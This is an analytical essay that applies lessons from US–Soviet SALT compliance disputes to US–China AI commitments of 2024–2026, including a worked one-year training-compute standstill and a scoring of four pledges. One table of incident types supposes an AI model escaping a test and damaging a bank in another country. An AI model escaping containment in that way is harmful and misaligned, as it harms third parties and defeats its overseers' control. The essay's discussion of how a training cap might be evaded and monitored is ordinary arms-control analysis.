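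Separate statements work badly when no such text exists. In the SALT I talks, the United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the two sides could not agree on what "heavy" meant. On the last day, the American delegation announced that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet delegation had made clear that it disagreed, and in April 1973 the Soviets began testing a larger missile, the SS-19. The United States could complain only that the missile was inconsistent with the American statement. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former official responsible for compliance talks, told senators that Moscow gave no weight to such one-sided statements.

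For an AI commitment, leaders could still speak separately, as long as both endorsed one agreed annex of definitions.

### How exact the definitions should be

SALT II settled the argument over heavy missiles by defining them by weight. It also required a shared record of each side's forces to make sure that both governments counted in the same way. The United States did not need the Soviet figures for verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

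Graybeal warned that a definition could be too exact, because a numerical limit encourages the other side to design around it. He preferred the loose ban on concealment in SALT II and expected it to make Soviet conduct easier to challenge. That did not happen in the later dispute over coded missile telemetry, because each government could decide for itself what the clause meant. A loose rule had worked better in the ABM Treaty, where the Soviets stopped a suspicious use of a radar after the Americans asked about it, though they gave up little by switching it off.

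### Conditions, end dates and reviews

Carter's only condition for restraint was Soviet compliance, but Reagan added others. One was that the Soviet Union reverse its military buildup. The SALT limits allowed much of that buildup, so Moscow could have complied with every limit and still not met Reagan's condition. The Heritage Foundation wanted "absolute symmetry" in compliance with every provision, which would have let a dispute over one missile release the United States from all the limits. A better text would list the provisions on which each side's restraint depends and rule out any other conditions.

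Because the pledge had no end date of its own, critics could cite the treaty's expiry as an argument against keeping it. The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, but the pledge came up for review only when a new submarine was about to exceed a limit, which was when the pledge was hardest to keep. A review scheduled some months before the next deployment that would exceed a limit would give both governments time to adjust the limit or plan a weapon's retirement.

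### The Standing Consultative Commission

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) was a US–Soviet body that met in Geneva at least twice a year. The ABM Treaty provided for it, and the two governments established it in December 1972. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They could discuss suspected violations and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something odd without alleging a breach. The SCC also wrote procedures for dismantling weapons and could consider amendments. It had no outside chairman and could not rule on disputes.

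The SCC's proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them, although the US government told several congressional committees about the results. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, thought this privacy had contributed substantially to the SCC's success. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets would "tolerate pretty much any form of address" in private, even the word "cheating", but that they reacted badly to public accusations.

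By then the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance with the 1972 agreements, and the Soviets had raised several of their own. Three cases show how the process worked:

- **An air defense radar.** In 1973 and 1974 the Soviets seemed to be using one to track ballistic missiles, which might have been a step toward a forbidden missile defense. They denied it, but the activity stopped soon after the United States raised the matter.
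- **Late dismantling.** In early 1976 the Soviets missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. They admitted this before the Americans could complain, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to start no sea trials of submarines carrying replacement missiles until then. The State Department reported that they met both conditions. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing American intelligence, wrote that they did not finish until October.
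- **Shelters over American silos.** The Soviets complained that these blocked the view of their satellites. The United States said the shelters only kept out the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half, and in 1979 it stopped using them.

In each case, the accused government could fix the problem without giving up a weapon it wanted, so the record is weaker evidence of how the SCC would handle a complaint against a major program.

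#### Using it for a treaty not in force

SALT II gave the SCC many new tasks, such as agreeing on procedures for dismantling weapons and on how to recognize future heavy bombers. According to Everard in *Arms Control Discourse*, work on these tasks began in 1979 but stopped in spring 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The SCC continued because the ABM Treaty was still in force.

The SCC could therefore discuss SALT II, but without the procedures the treaty had assumed. In September 1982 the Americans charged that the Soviets had secretly deployed the SS-16, a missile SALT II banned. The Soviets denied deploying it and added that no clause of SALT II applied to it. The talks deadlocked. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, written for the October 1985 session, still listed the SS-16 as a possible American complaint. It also raised the question of how to answer a Soviet proposal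 for another way to dismantle submarine launchers, so both governments still found the SCC useful for practical matters.

In 1985 the SCC also produced an understanding on the use of air defense radars during missile defense tests. The understanding concerned the ABM Treaty, which both governments accepted as binding. The treaty's legal status probably helped them agree, but they also had much less to lose by agreeing than in the dispute over new missiles.

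### The SS-25 dispute

The Soviet claim that the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13, rather than a forbidden second new type, depended largely on the 5 percent rule for throw-weight. According to FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), throw-weight included the warhead, certain devices for aiming it, and decoys or other aids to get past defenses.

American estimates of the difference varied widely. The press reported 50 percent, Everard gives about 90 percent, and FAS reports an American claim that the SS-25 had twice the SS-13's throw-weight. In June 1986 Soviet officials replied that the Americans had left out the SS-13's guidance device and its aids for getting past defenses, and had counted a package of instruments that the SS-25 carried only during tests.

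The United States also argued that the SS-25 broke the treaty even if it was an old type, as the Soviets claimed. For missile types tested before May 1979, a single warhead fitted with an aiming device had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. The Americans estimated that the SS-25's warhead made up about 45 percent.

A Stanford research group quoted by Everard saw only a small chance that the SS-25 was within the 5 percent limit, but called the Soviet case "reasonable though legalistic". Secretary of State Shultz conceded that there were questions about whether the missile might "in a purely technical sense" fit the treaty's language. The scholar Gloria Duffy added that the extra throw-weight had little military importance. The SS-25 mattered because it was mobile and therefore hard to destroy.

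The Soviet Union could have strengthened its case by supplying the weights of the SS-13's parts. According to Duffy, it never did, and the Americans at the SCC simply demanded an end to the program. Negotiators later adopted a better rule in START, where a protocol published by FAS defines each missile's throw-weight as the greatest it had demonstrated in flight tests. A similar clause in SALT II would have prevented much of the argument over what to count, although the Americans would still have needed readable test data.

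### From private questions to public verdicts

Congress required Reagan to report on Soviet compliance. The first report, in January 1984, covered seven issues. Four concerned SALT II or the ABM Treaty: coded telemetry, the SS-25, the SS-16, and a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A second report, in early 1985, added six more issues.

The American charge about the SS-25 hardened over time. In 1983 a presidential advisory committee called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and a violation probable. From 1985 the reports called the missile a definite violation, and Defense Secretary Weinberger called the violation "unquestionable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the American charges as mythical, in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. Moscow had answered the first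 report with its own list of complaints, which included the new American missiles in Europe and early-warning radars in the United States. The Americans had already given the SCC technical information about the radars.

The American charges varied in strength. The one about Krasnoyarsk was right, as the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989. The SS-16 charge was much weaker, since American satellites reportedly never saw the missile at the suspected base. In late 1985, many intelligence analysts concluded from movements of equipment that the Soviets were removing the missile.

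Public charges also made compromise harder. Shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in 1985, Republican senator Steve Symms warned in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* that the Senate would not approve a new treaty until the Soviets reversed their violations. He counted 32 violations that Reagan had officially certified and alleged five more. When Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in May 1986, he cited as proof of Soviet violations his own three reports, which no neutral body had examined.

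Everard argues that the administration disliked SALT and chose not to use the SCC to settle these disputes. The December 1985 report, for example, accused the Soviets of probable violations in the use of air defense radars without mentioning the understanding reached that year. The opposite reading is that the Soviets exploited loose wording, withheld the data that could have cleared them, and would have kept deploying the SS-25 however the Americans raised the issue. Both readings have support. The Krasnoyarsk radar shows that distrust of Moscow was justified, but the case against the SS-25 was less certain than the word "unquestionable" suggested.

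An arbiter might not have changed Soviet plans or Reagan's view of SALT, but even a non-binding opinion on how to measure throw-weight would have made it harder for either government to treat its own interpretation as established fact.

### Choosing a response

A government that suspects a breach can ask about it privately, leave the agreement, or do something in between. Stronger responses do more damage if the suspicion is wrong, while weaker ones give a cheater more time.

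| Response | If the suspicion is wrong | If the other side is cheating | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Little harm | It gains time | Soviet radar use stopped |
| Public charge | Hard to withdraw | It loses reputation but keeps its gain | Compliance reports from 1984 |
| Proportionate response | Some harm, limited if reversible | It loses part of its gain | Extra American weapons, as Heritage proposed |
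| Suspension | Both sides lose information | It may find further cheating easier to hide | Russia and New START in 2023 |
| Exit | A sound agreement ends | It loses the other side's restraint but also becomes free to expand | The United States and SALT in 1986 |

False alarms are a strong reason to begin with a query. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is cheating, and monitors detect 90 percent of violations but wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent rivals. After one alarm, the chance of a real violation is

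(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49 percent.

A government that left the commitment at the first alarm would be wrong about half the time. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the probability of a real violation to about 94 percent. Two satellites that photograph the same building are not independent, because the same innocent explanation could account for both pictures.

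*Great strategic debate*, an article in *Foreign Policy*, recommended raising issues routinely and in confidence. If a government asks questions only when it is alarmed, every question will seem like an accusation. Graybeal added that delay increases suspicion, and advised against making the resolution of one complaint depend on resolving another.

A proportionate response should match the suspected breach and stop when the other side corrects it. Reagan called the 131st cruise-missile bomber an "appropriate response", but he did not offer to remove it if the Soviets gave up the SS-25, and many more bombers were due to follow. Heritage's proposals for more Minuteman missiles and B-1 bombers had the same weakness.

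Suspension can preserve part of an agreement. After Russia suspended New START, *Don't Trust and Don't Verify. New Normality for New START*, from the Russian International Affairs Council, predicted that Russia and the United States would probably keep to the treaty's limits despite regular mutual complaints, as they had with SALT II. Both countries kept to the limits until the treaty expired, though American doubts about the Russian warhead count grew.

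### Notice before leaving

SALT II would have required six months' notice before withdrawal and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind it. Since the treaty was not in force, Reagan did not have to give notice, but six months passed between his announcement and the breach, which gave Congress and the allies time to object. The delay also gave the Soviet Union time to make an offer, but at a special SCC session in July the Soviets rejected Reagan's proposal for a new form of mutual restraint.

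A political commitment can include a notice period too. Neither government could enforce it, but a leader who ignored it would break the promise to give notice as well as the promise of restraint.

### A worked example: one year of notice and restraint

Suppose the United States and China agree to a one-year standstill on the size of AI training runs. The numbers below are illustrative. A real agreement would have to set the ceiling just above the largest run either country had completed.

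1. **Status.** This is a political commitment with no legal force. Both governments publish the same text in English and Chinese.
2. **Ceiling.** For one year, neither government will carry out a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP or allow one by an organization based in its country, wherever the chips are.
3. **Counting.** A run includes all the training of one model, at every site and at every stage, including training after the first version is finished.
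4. **Notice.** Each government gives 30 days' notice of any run expected to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The notice states the approximate size and the planned dates, but no technical methods.
5. **Questions.** A joint group of officials and technical experts meets every three months in private. A government answers any question within 14 days, and the group meets within another 14 if the answer is not enough.
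6. **Outside opinion.** If the group cannot agree, three experts give a non-binding opinion on the facts within 30 days. Each government chooses one, and those two choose the third.
7. **Responses.** If one side gives late notice twice, the other may delay its own notices by the same amount. If one side exceeds the ceiling, the other may carry out one run of the same size.
8. **Condition.** Each side's restraint depends only on the other's compliance with points 2 to 5, and not on trade, export controls or other disputes.
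9. **Review and end.** The governments review the ceiling after six months. The commitment ends after one year unless both renew it.
10. **Exit.** Either government may leave after 60 days' notice with reasons. Until then it keeps to every term. A change of leader does not end the commitment.

Point 4 gives a number of days because SALT II required notice of some missile launches only "well in advance" and left the details to the SCC. An American president would find it hard to carry out point 2 without a new law or the companies' cooperation. The joint group is much smaller than the US–China executive council and technical body that Scher and colleagues propose, because a one-year promise does not need a permanent organization.

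#### A late notice

An American company plans a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs no notice. Partway through, it extends the run to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the notice threshold but far below the ceiling. It tells the government two weeks later.

The best American response is to report the mistake before China asks, as the Soviets did with their late dismantling in 1976. Washington sends the missing notice, explains the delay, and asks the company not to start another large run until it has a better reporting procedure. Under point 7, China may not retaliate for a first late notice. If another notice is late, China may delay its own, which penalizes lateness without ending the agreement.

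The case also shows that point 4 of the draft does not cover runs that grow after they start. The joint group could close this gap at its next meeting by requiring notice within five days of any such increase.

#### An ambiguous data center

American satellites find a new Chinese data center with a 200-megawatt power supply. China has announced no large training run. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site could run about 140,000 of them. At half their maximum speed, these chips would reach the notice threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days and the ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 165 days.

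The United States privately asks about the site. China answers that the site runs existing models for customers, which a satellite photograph cannot confirm or disprove. China could offer power records, since running models for the public usually follows daily demand while a training run draws fairly steady power. The records would be useful but not conclusive, because an operator could deliberately vary the load.

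If the answer does not satisfy the Americans, the process would end on day 58, after the meeting and the experts' opinion. A run that began on the day of the question could not pass the ceiling until more than three months after that. But with chips three times as fast, the run would pass it on day 55. The governments would have to shorten the timetable as hardware improved, or start asking questions while sites were still being built.

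If the experts conclude that they cannot tell whether a violation occurred, the draft allows no retaliation, which could reward cheating. The United States could reduce this danger by preparing a large run of its own without starting it. It could also decline to renew after a year. A short term limits both the harm from undetected cheating and the temptation to leave over a false alarm.

#### A change of president

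Halfway through the year, a new US president takes office after criticizing the agreement during the campaign. Reagan was in a similar position in 1981. While his administration argued over what to do about SALT, the SCC session planned for March was delayed until late May. Point 10 is meant to prevent such a gap by keeping notices and meetings going while the president decides.

The president could let the commitment run to its end date without endorsing it, which is easier than signing it again. A president who wanted to leave would give 60 days' notice. China could use that time to seek changes or prepare its own next run, but this would help only so much, because an American company could bring a run to just below the ceiling during the notice period and exceed it on day 61. To guarantee a longer warning, the governments could add a rule that no run started before the notice expires may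 ever exceed the ceiling. A company would then have to start over, which would take another 165 days at a 200-megawatt site but only 33 at a 1,000-megawatt site.

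## Judging the US–China AI commitments of 2024 to 2026

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the leaders of the United States and China made four promises about AI. None contains a number, and the two governments described them in separate statements instead of signing a joint text.

| When and where | Promise | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House summary | Official summary making the same point |
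| May 2026, Beijing | Hold talks between the two governments on AI | Press reports | Foreign Ministry spokesperson |
| September 2026, Washington | Hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | Official statement |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television | Not in the official account of the meeting |

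### The nuclear pledge of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this wording, so it is the best documented of the four promises. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, published by Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, describes later unofficial talks in which experts from both countries used the Lima consensus as a starting point for discussing AI and nuclear weapons.

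The promise covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves out software that reads radar and satellite data and warns leaders of an attack, even though a false warning could lead them to order a launch. The two presidents also agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, but this wording does not rule out any particular system.

### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments had already held one round of official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) called the talks in-depth and constructive. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the talks produced no joint statement or cooperation project.

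Donald Trump and Xi agreed to try again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They promised only to hold a dialogue between the governments, as the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun described it in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they were part of a regular round of trade negotiations.

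The September statements are the easiest to compare because *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The sentences otherwise match so closely that negotiators had probably agreed on the wording.

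The two sides had apparently not agreed on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders would use "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese statement and Xi's published remarks in November used "AI". The Chinese Foreign Ministry used "super intelligence" only when reporting what Trump had said (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

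The difference in wording matters little for now, because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers normally use the word for AI far more capable than people, so a later government that wanted to escape a promise about "SI" could argue that it covered only such systems. A sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this.

The two governments have disagreed before about what a shared term means. In May both adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their statements and found that they meant different things by it.

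### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
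- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version, which requires a human for every military decision, would already put both countries in breach. Warships in both navies carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. The third version would restrict very little, since commanders already decide when to launch a major operation. An officer could approve a campaign and then let software choose hundreds of targets.

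Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". The strike on the school in Minab might not have broken even a strict version of the promise, because a person can approve a strike based on outdated information.

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it also covers civilian AI, but it is Xi's proposal, not an agreement between the two leaders. The account does not mention military operations.

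China has therefore neither confirmed nor contradicted Bessent's version. The United States was in a similar position after its unilateral statement on heavy missiles in 1972, except that the Soviets had openly disagreed. More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

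### What counts as an incident

The White House did not define an incident in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. In November Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each country's models. These descriptions settle some cases but not others:

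| Event | Would it require an alert? |
|---|---|
| A model escapes from a test and damages a bank in the other country | Almost certainly |
| A laboratory finds that its unreleased model can break into widely used software | Unclear, because no harm has happened yet |
| Criminals in a third country attack an American hospital with a downloaded Chinese model | Unclear, and the Chinese government may not know about it |
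| An intelligence agency uses AI to hack the other government | Possibly, but no government would report its own operation |

The second case is close to the concern that led China to negotiate. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Writing in the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee says that Chinese officials first suspected hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access, but later began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese networks exposed. A channel that covered only accidents would not address that worry.

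### Whether the channel is working

There is little evidence that it is. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he gave no start date for the channel or procedure for handling alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

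After the meeting, Bessent credited the military understanding to the two presidents rather than to the dialogue. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. Until one of the governments confirms that the channel is open, a planner should assume that it has been agreed but not opened.

Setting up a line also does not guarantee that anyone will answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Operators of the US–Soviet hotline, set up in 1963, sent each other test messages every hour, so both sides knew it worked. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for a similar habit of regular contact on AI. Routine test messages would cost almost nothing and, if the governments announced them, would show outsiders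 that the channel was open.

It is also unclear who would handle an alert about military AI. The September talks took place within the trade negotiations, which the Treasury leads for the United States. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Both arrangements could fail to cover a military AI accident. The link to trade is also a weakness, because a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

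### Scoring the four pledges

The table below scores each pledge on seven conditions drawn from the SALT II record. A score of 2 means the pledge clearly meets the condition, 1 means it partly does and 0 means it does not. Reagan's no-undercut pledge, as it stood in 1982, serves as a benchmark.

| Condition | No-undercut pledge, 1982 | Nuclear decisions, 2024 | Agreement to talk, May 2026 | Dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Military decisions, November 2026 |
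|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable limit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual visibility | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rough parity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low cost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Complaints procedure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| End date or review date | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Domestic support | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total out of 14** | **11** | **6** | **7** | **8** | **3** |

The scores are judgments, and the equal weights are arbitrary. Based on the SALT II evidence, requiring little sacrifice should count for more than parity. The totals are mainly useful for finding what each pledge lacks.

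The nuclear pledge will probably last because it requires almost nothing of either country. The United States had already adopted a policy in 2022 of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and no government has an obvious interest in letting software start a nuclear war. But neither country can see inside the other's command system, so a long period without complaints would not prove that both were keeping the pledge.

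The agreement to talk scores well for a similar reason. Everyone could see whether the meeting happened, and holding it took only some officials' time. The September agreement gets an extra point for setting a date for the next exchange and another for giving each side somewhere to raise questions. Keeping the agreement may become harder once the governments define an incident, because a useful definition will sometimes require one of them to reveal an embarrassing failure or a weakness that others could exploit.

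The Shenzhen understanding has the lowest score but could become the most important of the four. If it means only that a person must launch a major operation, it would be easy to keep but would change little. If it means that a person must approve each use of force, it would conflict with weapons already in service, and limits that conflict with existing plans tend to fail early. A workable version might name a few decisions that software must never make alone, such as opening fire on the other country's forces outside an existing conflict, but neither side could inspect the other's software.

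None of the four commitments resembles a SALT II ceiling. They are closer to the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, which also had no agreed way to prove a violation.

### Other countries

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so a deal between them covered most of the danger. AI is less concentrated. Going by the shares Bogaart and colleagues reported, countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, nearly twice China's share.

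For now, other countries matter more as hosts of computing power than as competitors. Some of the computing power outside the United States and China belongs to American companies or serves American or Chinese customers. Chinese organizations rent chips in overseas data centers, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict this, AsiaOne reports. A limit that counted only training done on Chinese or American soil would be easy to avoid. Counting training by the developer's home country, as in the worked example, would help, but the two governments would still need the host country to supply records or admit inspectors.

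If the United States and China agreed to slow down for several years, a well-funded developer in a third country could catch up, much as China's growing arsenal has made New START's limits less attractive to Washington. A short commitment carries less of this risk than a long one.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and China made a similar promise at Lima. These promises are limited because Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not part of either statement.

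### Models anyone can download

SALT II covered missiles that stayed under the control of the governments that built them. But neither the US nor China can promise how people will use an AI model once its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove its safeguards and run it privately.

This affects the incident channel first. After Shenzhen, Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If the attackers downloaded the model, the Chinese government may be unable to warn anyone or stop them. Tracing the model to a Chinese company also does not show that China ordered the attack. The channel would need to let a government ask for technical help without making an accusation.

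Open release also affects what the two countries could trade. The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. A ban on publishing the weights of very capable models would therefore mainly restrict Chinese companies, while a cap on the size of training runs, set near the largest ones, would mainly restrict American companies. In principle, each country could accept the limit that hurt it more in exchange for the other limit.

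China would have good reasons to refuse. Open models attract foreign users to its companies and make other countries less dependent on American suppliers. Lee's account of the reaction to Mythos suggests that Beijing would want access to defensive tools in return. In the same DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo proposes that Washington consider including China in arrangements for defensive uses of the strongest models. The obvious risk is that either country could also use such tools to find flaws in the other's software.

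In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping open models off the agenda, along with export controls and access to American models. They want a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse, with both technical experts and senior officials in each delegation. This is sensible advice for a first round, since the excluded subjects could easily end the talks. But it would postpone the question of open models, which becomes harder to settle with each release.

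### Agreements among many countries

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which stated that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to cooperate on research and risk assessment but set no limits. Their consensus was weak: at the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

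Britain made a new attempt on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its disclosure part could give other governments a role in a system like the US–China channel. However, Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so American support is doubtful.

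### Whether to go further

At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that it had harmful elements that needed careful management. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position still allows bilateral promises. Trump had accepted the incident channel that month but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

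Bessent has argued most often for protecting that lead. In June he said the biggest AI risk to the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

This is a serious objection to a training cap that nobody can check, because the United States might stop while China continued in secret. It is weaker against a verified cap at the current American level, which would stop American companies from pulling further ahead but also stop Chinese companies from overtaking them. The objection hardly applies to incident alerts or human control of weapons, and Bessent himself said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

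Xi has asked for more, calling for coordination on safety at Shenzhen and for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. China has reasons beyond safety to want these. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference, according to Asia Times (2026), and common rules could help its companies sell to them. A country that is behind also has reason to favor rules that slow the leader, though it might reject a cap that made its inferior position permanent. Xi has not publicly offered to limit Chinese training runs or military systems, so it is unclear how much restraint China would accept.

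Some of the people building AI want their governments to prepare for a stronger agreement. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, which is a smaller step than an agreement to slow down. The tools would take years to develop, so even a government that expects to win the race could support the work as insurance, in case its leader wanted a verified limit in a crisis. Amodei's proposals for American legislation would complement these tools, because Washington also needs the power to make its own companies comply.

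Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish one sentence on military AI in both English and Chinese, define what counts as an incident, and name the offices that will answer messages sent through the channel, all without reducing the American lead in AI.
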